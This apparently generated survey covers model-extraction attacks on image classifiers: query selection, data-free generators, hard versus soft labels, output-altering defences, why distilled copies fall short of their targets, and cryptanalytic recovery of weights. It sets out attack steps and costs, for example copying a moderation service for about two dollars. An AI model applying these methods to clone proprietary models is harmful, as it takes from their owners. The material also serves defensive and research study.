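A copier with a large pool of images can choose which ones to query. In the adaptive version of *Knockoff Nets*, a program learns which categories of image to draw from. It favours those that get confident predictions from the target, because such images are probably close to the target's training data. When the pool included the target's own training images among 2.2 million others, the bird surrogate reached 68.3% accuracy after 10,000 queries, while random selection needed 60,000.

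When the pool contained only unrelated images, the gains were mostly small, and on the eye-disease task the method could lower accuracy. With ImageNet images, accuracy on that task was 44.6%, compared with 47.7% when images were chosen at random. The eye-disease target model gave high-confidence predictions for every image it received, including images unrelated to eyes, so its confidence didn't help in choosing between them.

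Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, selected images in the opposite way. They first trained the surrogate on a collection of unlabelled images without querying the target at all, so that it learned general features. Then they worked in rounds, computing the entropy of the surrogate's prediction for each remaining image,

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability it gives to class i. Entropy is highest when the surrogate spreads its probability evenly, so they sent the high-entropy images to the target, retrained on the answers, and repeated the process.

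Orekondy and colleagues got worse surrogates when they rewarded querying images on which the target was uncertain than when they rewarded querying images on which it was confident. This is surprising because seeking out uncertain images is standard in active learning, the study of how to choose which data to label. The difference is probably due to the pool of images. An uncertain image is likely to be near a decision boundary, and therefore useful to query, if every image in the pool is relevant. But when most of the pool is irrelevant, a bird classifier's uncertainty usually just means that the picture isn't of a bird.

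Zhao and colleagues copied a commercial service that flags sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. Their copy reached 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. Part of that fidelity is agreement that any competent model would have reached without copying the service.

Another way to choose inputs is to start with a few real images and keep altering them, using the surrogate's gradients to find changes that move its prediction towards another class. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested two versions of this technique on their CIFAR-10 target. After 50,000 queries, fidelity was 41.2% and 43.6%, about half of what they got from CIFAR-100 images. Altering a few images probably works less well than using a varied set.

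### Inputs made by a generator

Someone who has no images to query with can train a network, called a generator, to make them. In DFME, the data-free method of Truong and colleagues, the generator turns random numbers into an image, which both the target and the surrogate classify. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce the disagreement between their outputs and the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing images on which the surrogate doesn't yet match the target.

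Training the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the image changes, and that depends on the target's gradients, which DFME has to estimate from extra queries. It moves the image x a small distance ε in a random direction u, measures the disagreement L again, and computes

(L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε

which is approximately the slope of L in that direction. Averaging over more directions gives a better estimate but costs one more query for each. With one direction, 71% of the queries went to training the surrogate directly, and with ten directions only 31% did.

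DFME needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it estimated the gradient from one random direction, and 20 million when it used ten. A single random direction is almost unrelated to the true gradient, but the sign of the slope still shows which way along it the disagreement between surrogate and target increases. When Truong and colleagues flipped that sign at random half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

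The choice of loss mattered more. KL divergence has very small gradients once the two models are close, so the generator has little to learn from. DFME instead sums the absolute differences between the two models' logits, which raised the copy's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% after 20 million queries. Logits recovered from probabilities are off by an unknown constant, which does affect this loss. Truong and colleagues removed the constant by shifting the logits to average zero, after checking on three networks that the true logits averaged within 0.00002 of zero. Without the shift, accuracy was 73.2%.

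DFME's 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues quoted in 2018, excluding the queries spent on finding good settings. Results are also hard to reproduce. When Truong and colleagues reran a rival method, MAZE, on CIFAR-10, they got 45.6% accuracy and couldn't match the published figure.

*Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes two further weaknesses of generators. A generator can produce the same few images over and over, and the images on which target and surrogate disagree most may be outliers that teach the surrogate nothing useful. Fang and colleagues reward the generator for images that differ from its earlier ones, but their full method uses the target's internal layers, so it doesn't work on a black box.

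Later work has made the training steadier. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) introduced MetaDFME, which reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries and kept improving, while the accuracy of an earlier method, DisGUIDE, rose more slowly and fluctuated. On CIFAR-100, both methods were more than twice as accurate after 10 million queries as DFME was after 30 million.

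The largest reductions in queries have come from giving the copier some knowledge of real images. An extension of the rival method in *MAZE* (Kariyappa and colleagues, 2021) used a small amount of real data and needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) generates its queries with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. With 5,000 queries that returned only hard labels, its CIFAR-10 surrogate was 81.6% accurate. Under the same limits, DisGUIDE reached 12.6%, where guessing would give 10%. The diffusion approach also uses real data, though indirectly, because the diffusion model was trained on a large collection of photographs.

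The CIFAR-10 results make the trade-off between queries and prior knowledge plain:

| Source of inputs | What came back | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own training images, with the rest unlabelled (Jagielski and colleagues) | Probabilities | 250 | 88.0% |
| Target's own training images, no others (Jagielski and colleagues) | Probabilities | 4,000 | 86.5% |
| Diffusion model (*Explore the vulnerability*) | Hard labels | 5,000 | 81.6% |
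| CIFAR-100 images (Sadeghzadeh and colleagues) | Probabilities | 50,000 | 79.9% |
| Generator with no prior data (Truong and colleagues) | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% |

Oksuz and colleagues do not rank methods across papers because the targets, surrogates and outputs all differ, and small differences in this table are not meaningful. But differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 250 queries and 20 million.

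### What a hard label leaves out

With N classes, a hard label conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and about 10 for a thousand. Hard labels for all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would therefore convey at most 13 million bits. The target trained on a billion images has 193 million parameters, so this is at most 0.07 bits per parameter, far too little to determine the weights. A surrogate can still match the target on ordinary photographs, since that requires much less information.

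Most answers convey less than the limit because the surrogate can already predict them. If a ten-class surrogate predicts the target's label correctly 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other classes, a new hard label conveys about 0.8 bits on average. This is one reason later queries help less than early ones, and why it helps to query images on which the surrogate is unsure.

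A soft label can carry much more information than a hard label. Ten probabilities rounded to two decimals and adding up to 1 have about 4 trillion possible combinations, equivalent to 42 bits. Few answers carry nearly that much information, since a confident target often returns something like 1.00 and nine zeros. The extra information is greatest when the target divides its probability among several classes.

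Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured the difference in fidelity using 50,000 queries each time, with images from outside the target's data. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Target | Images sent | Fidelity with all probabilities | Fidelity with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 24.7% |
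| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 34.6% |

When the target returned only hard labels instead of probabilities, the surrogate scored 8 to 13 points lower with ten classes and about 30 points lower with a hundred. A hard label omits the target's ranking of the wrong classes, and that ranking is longer when there are more classes.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, found that hard labels did slightly better than soft labels when the query images were far from the target's data, although their text and table give different figures. The target's probabilities for such images may be mostly noise, but the much larger gaps in favor of soft labels in the HODA experiments suggest otherwise.

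Hard labels can be enough to make a near-exact copy of a small target if the copier computes the target's weights instead of training on its answers. Carlini and colleagues presented a method in 2025 that did this in principle, but one step, determining on which side of its threshold each ReLU unit is active, took too many queries to carry out in practice. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) found a more efficient way to do this step in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures), and the copies agreed with their targets on more than 98% of labels. The smaller networks had only about 13,500 parameters.

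### Rounded, truncated and altered answers

Commercial services usually return more than a hard label but less than a full soft label. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues listed seven products from Microsoft, Google, Face++ and Clarifai. Six returned the most likely classes with their probabilities, and one returned only the top class with its probability.

Orekondy and colleagues tested how much limiting the output of their 256-class target hinders copying. Surrogates trained on the label alone reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities. Revealing two probabilities raised this to 91%, and revealing five raised it to 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced accuracy by only about 1%. These surrogates were trained at temperature 1, where the small probabilities lost to rounding hardly matter.

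Because leaving out digits or classes does so little to prevent copying, some defences alter the returned probabilities instead. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) presents gradient redirection, which chooses the changes so that a surrogate trained on the results updates its weights in a direction the defender has picked. The paper distinguishes copiers whose images share the target's subject matter from those whose images don't, because the choice of images affects how well copying works.

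A defence that alters the probabilities but leaves the top class unchanged can't push fidelity below what hard labels allow, because the copier can discard the probabilities and train on the class alone. The defence could still reduce fidelity by 30 points if the target has a hundred classes and the copier has unrelated images. With ten classes the reduction would be much smaller, and honest customers who rely on the probabilities would still get worse answers.

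*MISLEADER* avoids this by replacing the target with an ensemble of new models that answers all queries. The provider distils the target into the ensemble, training it against a simulated copier so that it keeps the target's behaviour for ordinary customers but is harder to imitate. Even a perfect copy of the ensemble would differ from the original target wherever the ensemble does.

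## Why training stops short of an exact copy

In self-distillation, the surrogate has the same architecture as the target, so it could match the target exactly by learning the same weights. Training rarely finds those weights or an equivalent set. Stanton and colleagues investigated why in 2021, and several later papers build on or dispute their experiments.

### A small network and a larger one

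Their easy case used LeNet-5, a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits. They trained a target on only 200 MNIST images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. They then distilled it into a surrogate with the same architecture, using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the surrogate agreed with the target on more than 99% of test images. The target was wrong on about 15% of the test images, so the surrogate must have reproduced nearly all of its mistakes.

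ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, was much harder to copy. No public source offered more images like those in CIFAR-100, so Stanton and colleagues added synthetic ones from an image generator trained on that dataset. The copy's agreement with the original on test images rose as they added more, but stayed below 80%.

Agreement was similar in other self-distillation experiments, at 85.5% for a 50-layer ImageNet classifier and 86.5% for a text model that classified film reviews as favourable or not.

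Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for the mismatch. The transfer set might not contain enough information to rule out models other than the target, which they call an identifiability problem. If this were the only problem, the surrogate would match the target on the transfer set and differ from it elsewhere. Or training might fail to find weights that fit the target's answers, which is an optimisation problem. The two models would then disagree even on the transfer set.

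### Adding more data

To test the data explanation, researchers distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into a single ResNet-56 and varied the transfer set. They rotated images, changed their colours, blended pairs of them, and added synthetic images, random noise or photographs of house numbers. The ensemble labelled all of these images.

The surrogate agreed with the target most often, on 86% of test images, when it was distilled using blended images at temperature 4. The ordinary recipe of small shifts and mirror images reached 84.5% at the same temperature, only 1.5 percentage points lower. Using noise or images of house numbers produced a worse surrogate than the ordinary recipe. Control surrogates distilled from a different ensemble often agreed with the target nearly as well, so much of the 86% agreement wasn't specific to copying the target.

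Another possible problem was that the target had already trained on the images in the transfer set, so its outputs on them might not be typical of its outputs on new images. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained target ensembles on one half. Surrogates distilled on the other half had higher fidelity than those distilled on the half the target had trained on. Using both halves raised fidelity further, but the best agreement was only about 85%.

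### Disagreement on the transfer set

The surrogates also did not fully match the answers they trained on. With 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set, the ResNet-56 surrogate agreed with its target on only 95% of them. Agreement on the transfer set was just 60% when it included images that were rotated, flipped upside down and recoloured all at once. Yet this combination gave better agreement on test images than some alterations that were easier to fit. A more varied transfer set gives more information about the target but is harder to match.

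To study the failure more closely, Stanton and colleagues switched to ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that couldn't match its target even on a transfer set with ordinary shifts and mirror images. They replaced its batch normalisation layers, which store running statistics and can make two networks with identical weights behave differently. Agreement on the transfer set was 79% after 300 epochs, or passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. The last 4,000 epochs added only about two points, so even if progress continued at that rate, full agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. Adam, a different training algorithm, gave lower agreement.

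The two networks differ in where they lose fidelity:

| Self-distillation on CIFAR-100 | Agreement on the transfer set | Agreement on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, with 50,000 synthetic images | 95% | below 80% |
| ResNet-20, ordinary transfer set | 79% | 77% |

Almost all of ResNet-20's fidelity loss already appears on the transfer set, which supports the optimisation explanation. The larger ResNet-56 loses five points there and at least another 15 between the transfer set and the test images, so limited data still seems to account for most of its gap. Stanton and colleagues' conclusion that optimisation is the root cause of low fidelity therefore fits ResNet-20 better than ResNet-56.

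### Starting part-way to the target's weights

The most direct evidence of an optimisation problem comes from changing the surrogate's starting point. Training normally begins from random weights. Stanton and colleagues instead began from a mixture,

starting weights = λ · (target's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

where λ = 0 is an ordinary random start and λ = 1 is a finished copy. They then trained each ResNet-20 surrogate as before. With λ at 0.25 or less, the surrogate still disagreed with the target on many inputs. At 0.375, agreement suddenly rose to nearly 100%, and it remained there for larger values.

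If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible set of weights, training moves downhill and usually stops at the bottom of whatever basin it enters. In the slices of this landscape that Stanton and colleagues plotted, the surrogates that started at 0 and 0.25 ended in a different basin from the target's, with a higher loss, while the one that started at 0.375 ended in the target's basin. The architecture, transfer set and training algorithm therefore allowed a nearly exact copy when training began close enough to the target's weights. An outsider can't choose such a starting point for a black box, because doing so requires those weights.

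Starting the surrogate from the target's initial random weights made no difference. Over ten trials, test agreement was 77.1% with the shared starting weights and 77.2% without them.

### Random differences between training runs

Jagielski and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2019 when they tested how closely a copier who knew every detail of a target's training could match it. Two random choices affect an ordinary training run, the starting weights and the order of the examples. They trained ten models on Fashion-MNIST in each setting, with both choices the same as the target's, only one the same, or neither. They then measured agreement with the target on test images, adversarial examples and images with random pixel values.

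| Inputs | Same start and order | Same order only | Same start only | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The models were about 90% accurate, so any two of them would agree on at least 80% of test images even if they made their errors on different images. Agreement was much lower on the other inputs. Even with the same initial weights and the same order of training data, the models differed, because graphics processors don't always perform additions in the same order, so rounding errors vary from run to run.

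Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity on test images. That limit may be slightly too strict, because they describe the figures as agreement between the ten models, and surrogates that agree with each other on 93.4% of inputs can have an average fidelity of up to 96.7%.

Tiny rounding errors can matter this much because training magnifies them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny changes to the weights early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge and settle in different minima. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Early sensitivity probably explains why sharing the target's starting weights doesn't help. The surrogate learns from the target's answers, while the target learned from true labels, so their updates differ from the first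 step.

The same kind of divergence appears in very small models. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of models on about 67 million artificial examples, each with 32 yes-or-no features. A linear model, whose loss has a single minimum, gave the most reproducible predictions. Adding a single hidden unit made the paired models' predictions differ more, especially when the examples arrived in different orders, even though both models in a pair had about the same loss.

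Snapp and Shamir distinguish two kinds of differences. Those caused by stopping training early shrink with more examples, but those caused by training reaching different minima do not. This applies only partly to distillation, because a surrogate with zero loss on every possible input would be functionally equivalent to the target, however different its weights. A minimum prevents an exact copy only if training stops there with some loss remaining.

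### Twenty times the target's data

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough transfer set would make the surrogate an exact copy. They used a collection of about six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, training targets on 60,000 of them and surrogates on up to 20 times as many.

As the transfer set grew, the surrogate's agreement with the target on training images and on test images converged, and the gap shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. But both converged to a value below 100%, even when the surrogate was larger than the target. Since the surrogate matched the target equally well on training and test images, overfitting to a small transfer set can't explain the remaining disagreement.

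This makes the ResNet-56 result easier to interpret. When the transfer set is of ordinary size, more data helps because the surrogate matches its training inputs much better than new ones. With enough data that gap disappears, and the remaining mismatch comes from the surrogate's failure to fit its training inputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues urge caution because they didn't tune the training settings, which suited their small networks particularly badly, and because they used the same image alterations for every network. Better training might have raised the limit on how closely the surrogates matched. In these experiments, higher temperatures made surrogates more accurate on test images but less faithful on the transfer set.

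### Systematic errors in the surrogate's confidence

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) offer a different account of the optimisation problem. They compared the two models' confidence on each input instead of averaging disagreement over all inputs. Across more than 20 image and text settings, where the target had low confidence, the surrogate was often even less confident. In most of the language settings, the surrogate was also more confident than the target on inputs where the target was already confident. The pattern appeared in self-distillation too, so a lack of capacity can't explain it.

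They trace it to the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression, the data vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others, and gradient descent fits the strong directions sooner. After training for time t, a model has learned a fraction

1 − exp(−ct)

of the solution in a direction of strength c. The target has therefore learned less than the full solution, and a surrogate trained on the target's answers learns only a fraction of that. If the target trains for time T and the surrogate for time t, the surrogate's share is

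(1 − exp(−ct)) · (1 − exp(−cT))

Suppose one direction has strength 3 and another 0.3. After one unit of time, the target has learned 95% of the strong direction and 26% of the weak one. A surrogate trained for the same time has learned 90% and 7%. The surrogate relies more heavily on the strong direction than the target does, which exaggerates the target's bias. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in small neural networks trained on digits.

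Slow learning in weak directions doesn't require training to get stuck in the wrong basin. Linear regression has only one minimum, and after ten units of time the surrogate in the example would have 95% and 25%, almost the same as its target. Slow learning could explain why ResNet-20 was still improving gradually after thousands of epochs, but it doesn't explain the sudden jump at λ = 0.375. In linear regression, starting closer to the target would reduce the remaining error proportionally, with no threshold. The jump is better evidence for separate basins, and both mechanisms may contribute to low fidelity.

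*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) found that surrogates trained to match the target's internal features had output probabilities closer to the target's than surrogates trained on its logits. This method isn't available for a black box, but the result again suggests that the surrogates trained on logits could have represented a closer copy than they learned.

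### When a less faithful copy is more accurate

A perfect copy has the same accuracy as its target, so a surrogate can only beat its target by disagreeing with it. Surrogates regularly beat their targets in self-distillation. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues reported gains of 0.20% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100, according to Lanzillotta and colleagues.

In the ResNet-56 experiments, the surrogate was more accurate than its target when the transfer set was small. As Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images, the surrogate became more faithful and its accuracy fell towards the target's. When they replaced the single target with an ensemble of three networks, which was considerably more accurate than the surrogate, the surrogate's accuracy rose slightly as its fidelity increased.

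Even with ensembles, the most faithful surrogate wasn't always the most accurate. In the experiment that split CIFAR-100 in half, surrogates that reused the target's training images had lower fidelity but higher accuracy than surrogates distilled on fresh images. The most faithful surrogates of ensembles were always the best calibrated, meaning their confidence most closely matched how often they were right.

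Nagarajan and colleagues explain how a surrogate can benefit from disagreeing with its target. They trained a ResNet-56 target on CIFAR-100 after deliberately mislabelling part of the dataset. Gradient descent learns wrong labels more slowly than right ones, so the target had low confidence in the wrong labels. The surrogate had even less confidence in them and was 3% more accurate than the target. The same bias can reduce accuracy if the target hasn't learned its training data well enough. Distillation improved accuracy when the ResNet-56 target fitted all of CIFAR-100, but reduced it when the target fitted only half.

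Lanzillotta and colleagues dispute that fidelity and accuracy are in tension. They compared distilled surrogates with models trained on the same images and their true labels, and found that larger gains in fidelity went with larger gains in accuracy. They focused on small transfer sets. Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, but by only about two points with all of it.

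These results are compatible with those of Stanton and colleagues. A surrogate far less accurate than its target can gain a lot of accuracy by agreeing with it more often. Once the two are about equally accurate, further agreement mostly means copying the target's remaining mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes the same split in theory, where the surrogate's error against the target falls but its error on the true task does not. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

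### Recovering the weights directly

An attacker who wants an exact copy can try to calculate the target's weights from its answers instead of training a surrogate on those answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this in 2019 for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Such a network is piecewise linear. As an input moves along a straight line, the output also changes along a straight line until some hidden unit switches on or off, and there the slope changes abruptly. The method works in four steps:

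1. **Find the kinks.** The copier queries points along a line through the input space. Measuring the slope at both ends of a segment gives two straight lines, and if the segment contains one kink it lies where they cross. A query at that point checks the prediction.
2. **Measure the weights.** At each kink, the copier measures how much the output's slope changes in each input direction. Only the unit that is switching contributes to the change.
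3. **Find each unit's sign.** The slope changes by the same amount whichever side of the kink the unit is active on. To find the active side, the copier picks an input that gives every hidden unit a value of zero, then moves it so that only one unit's value changes. The output responds only if that value becomes positive.
4. **Solve for the output layer.** Once the hidden layer is known, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations.

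For example, suppose a hidden unit has input weights of 3 and −6 and an output weight of 2. At its kink, the slope changes by 6 along the first input and by 12 along the second. If both inputs increase at the same rate, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 18 if the weights had the same sign, so the weights must be in the ratio 1 to −2. The copier needs only this ratio, and the unit's bias follows from the position of the kink.

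Jagielski and colleagues used this method to copy digit classifiers. Copies with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters agreed with their targets on all 10,000 test images, while those with 100,000 parameters disagreed on two. The attacks took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. The queries don't need to be realistic images, so the copier needs no data.

In larger networks, an occasional error in one weight caused errors in calculating a bias and then the output layer. Jagielski and colleagues corrected this by keeping the recovered hidden layer, adjusting its biases slightly, and training the output layer by gradient descent. This raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75% in the worst case. As in the part-way start, gradient descent worked well when most of the solution was already in place.

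The method needs much better access to the target than ordinary distillation does. The target must accept any input and return logits with 64-bit precision, and its hidden layer must have fewer units than the input has features. The method doesn't work if the target returns only labels, omits some classes or perturbs its probabilities.

### Networks that are hard to copy

No method can copy every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks with one hidden layer of 3k units take about pᵏ queries to copy, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. These are the networks mentioned earlier, whose output is zero almost everywhere. With 256 values per feature, such a network with 30 hidden units would take about 10²⁴ queries. Anyone using an efficient method must therefore assume that the target isn't one of these networks.

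Another theorem, from Das and colleagues, applies to learning algorithms in the statistical query model, which receive only noisy averages over many examples and never the exact answer to one. Any such algorithm needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to learn certain deep networks with random weights. Stochastic gradient descent is usually considered one of these algorithms because it averages over batches of examples. The theorem does not cover direct recovery, which depends on exact differences between individual answers.

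The theorem gives a reason why training might miss information in the target's answers. But trained networks are not random, and the theorem doesn't predict how faithfully a surrogate will copy a particular image classifier.

### Deeper networks and weaker access

Deeper networks are harder to recover because a kink may come from any layer, and the copier controls the inputs to later layers only indirectly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to work out what the second layer receives, and continues layer by layer to the output.

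"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that copied a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters using about 370,000 queries. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one trillionth, on any input in the permitted range. This is much stronger evidence of a close match than agreement on a test set. The attack assumed a known architecture, ReLU units and 64-bit outputs, and finding the signs of the weights could take time exponential in the width of a layer.

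Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues combined the two methods in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) and found that recovering the size of the weights had become the slow part. They copied a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, down from at least 150.

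Research since 2025 has mostly tried to remove the remaining assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the assumption that the copier knows the architecture. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other researchers extended recovery in 2026 to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Attacks on convolutional networks that use max pooling, a common way of summarising neighbouring values, still need raw outputs.

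Researchers still dispute how efficiently a copier can recover the weights from hard labels. The 2025 method of Carlini and colleagues was meant to take polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some units are almost always active. The usual way to recover a unit's weights requires an input that switches the unit off, and finding one for these units becomes exponentially harder with depth. Ignoring even one of them causes a noticeable error, so Ito and colleagues proposed a way to recover weights across layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports exact recovery of all signs from hard labels in polynomial time, but recovering signs is a different step and doesn't by itself answer the objection about units that rarely switch off.

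### Training a wider surrogate

Gradient descent can recover the weights of small networks if the surrogate has more units than the target. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) built deliberately difficult targets, including one with four inputs and four hidden units. They trained 20 surrogates of the same size as this target on its outputs, and none reached zero loss. Surrogates with at least twice as many hidden units came close enough to zero loss for the researchers to reconstruct the target exactly.

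The reconstruction relies on the fact that a wide surrogate must contain at least one copy of each of the target's hidden units to match the target perfectly. Its spare units can cancel one another out. Martinelli and colleagues trained several wide surrogates from different random starts and grouped similar units together. Copies of the target's units recurred across the surrogates, while the spare units varied. They merged each recurring group into a single unit, discarded the rest and fine-tuned the result. With surrogates four times as wide as the target, this method recovered 118 of 150 artificial targets.

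The same-size and wide surrogates learned from the same target's answers, so those answers contained enough information to determine the weights, and the same-size surrogates failed because of how they trained. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than a comparison with direct recovery, which chooses its own queries and measures the answers far more precisely than distillation normally does.

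Martinelli and colleagues also recovered networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, most with 64 hidden units and the largest with 256. The reconstructed logits typically differed from the target's by less than 0.01. For one digit classifier, pictures of clothing worked about as well as digits as queries. The method requires the target's probabilities or logits, and surrogates must be trained until almost no loss remains, which took too much computation for large networks. Enlarging the surrogate helped much less in Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, where doubling its depth raised test agreement by at most two or three points.

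## Small surrogates of larger targets

Most of the surrogates described so far were as large as their targets, so some setting of their weights would have reproduced the target, even if training didn't find it. A smaller surrogate may have no such setting. The disagreement that remains at its best possible weights is called approximation error, and more queries or better training can't reduce it.

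### A straight line against a curve

Suppose a target labels the points of a square, whose coordinates x and y both run from −1 to 1, according to whether they lie above or below the curve y = x². The surrogate is a linear classifier, so its boundary has to be a straight line. If that line is horizontal at a height c between 0 and 1, the two models disagree on an area of

2 · (1/3 − c + (4/3) · c^(3/2))

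which is smallest at c = 1/4. The disagreement then covers an area of 1/2 out of the square's 4, or 12.5% of evenly spread inputs, and tilting the line only makes it worse. If a trained linear surrogate disagreed with this target on 15% of inputs, better training could recover at most 2.5 percentage points.

A boundary made of k straight pieces can reduce the disagreement to 12.5%/k², which is 3.1% for two pieces and 0.5% for five. Giving the linear surrogate x² as an extra input would eliminate the error and add only one weight. Approximation error therefore depends on the surrogate's form as well as its size.

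Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, isolate this error in a model where the target multiplies its input by a matrix. The surrogate's matrix must have a lower rank, so its outputs depend on fewer independent combinations of the inputs. For example, if the target's matrix has singular values of 3, 2 and 1 and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best rank-2 surrogate drops the weakest direction and misses 1/14 of the variation in the output. Li and He bound the divergence between the target's and surrogate's training processes by a sum in which the term for the lost rank grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the terms for the target's own error stay roughly constant. With more data, the target's error therefore adds a negligible amount to the bound per example, but the amount added by the lost rank doesn't shrink.

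### Small targets and large surrogates

When the surrogate is much larger than the target, approximation error should be small, so disagreement must come mainly from the data and training. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, copied targets with 0.2, 2 and 64 million parameters. The surrogates were pretrained image classifiers that learned from the target's hard labels on images the target hadn't trained on.

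Pape and colleagues tested whether averaging many plausible networks gives a closer copy than training one. Their dropout and Bayesian surrogates average networks with randomly varied parts. One ensemble combines six networks with the same architecture, and the mixed ensemble combines six networks with different architectures. The table gives fidelity for surrogates based on ResNet152V2, a 152-layer network, and for the mixed ensemble.

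| Target | Target's accuracy | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Concrete dropout | Bayesian network | Ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 83.6% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 88.2% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| SVHN, small | 88.5% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
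| SVHN, medium | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| SVHN, large | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 95.8% |

The single surrogate disagreed with the small CIFAR-10 target on 15% of images, despite having roughly 300 times as many parameters. Fidelity was higher for the larger targets, probably because they were more accurate. A classifier that was always right would agree with the small target on about 83.6% of images and with the large one on about 93.7%, and these rates are nearly the same as the single surrogate's.

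The large target was a ResNet152V2, which gave surrogates with the same architecture an advantage. They beat InceptionV3 surrogates by 1.3 points on the large targets, but the two differed by less than half a point on the other targets. Averaging the randomly varied networks helped little because they made almost the same predictions.

### Shrinking the surrogate

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, give more direct evidence about small surrogates. A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision, and a jet tagger estimates the probability that the jet came from a top quark. Agarwal and colleagues distilled six targets, with 0.7 to 2.7 million parameters, into five surrogates with about 200,000 parameters each. They trained the surrogates on the true labels and the target's soft labels at temperature 2 and, for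 comparison, trained the same five networks on the true labels alone.

Distillation reduced the KL divergence from target to surrogate in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. The comparison networks rule out learning the task as the only cause of this gain in fidelity.

They then distilled the strongest target, a 2.1-million-parameter transformer pretrained on other jets, into two kinds of much smaller network: a standard transformer and L-GATr-slim, which has the symmetries of special relativity built in. The table gives accuracy as background rejection. A value of 500 means that one in 500 ordinary jets passes as a top-quark jet when the threshold lets through half of the real top-quark jets. The target scored 644.

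| Surrogate | Parameters | True labels only | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84,000 | 373 | 557 |
| Transformer | 16,000 | 318 | 488 |
| Transformer | 1,200 | 115 | 112 |
| L-GATr-slim | 181,000 | 482 | 640 |
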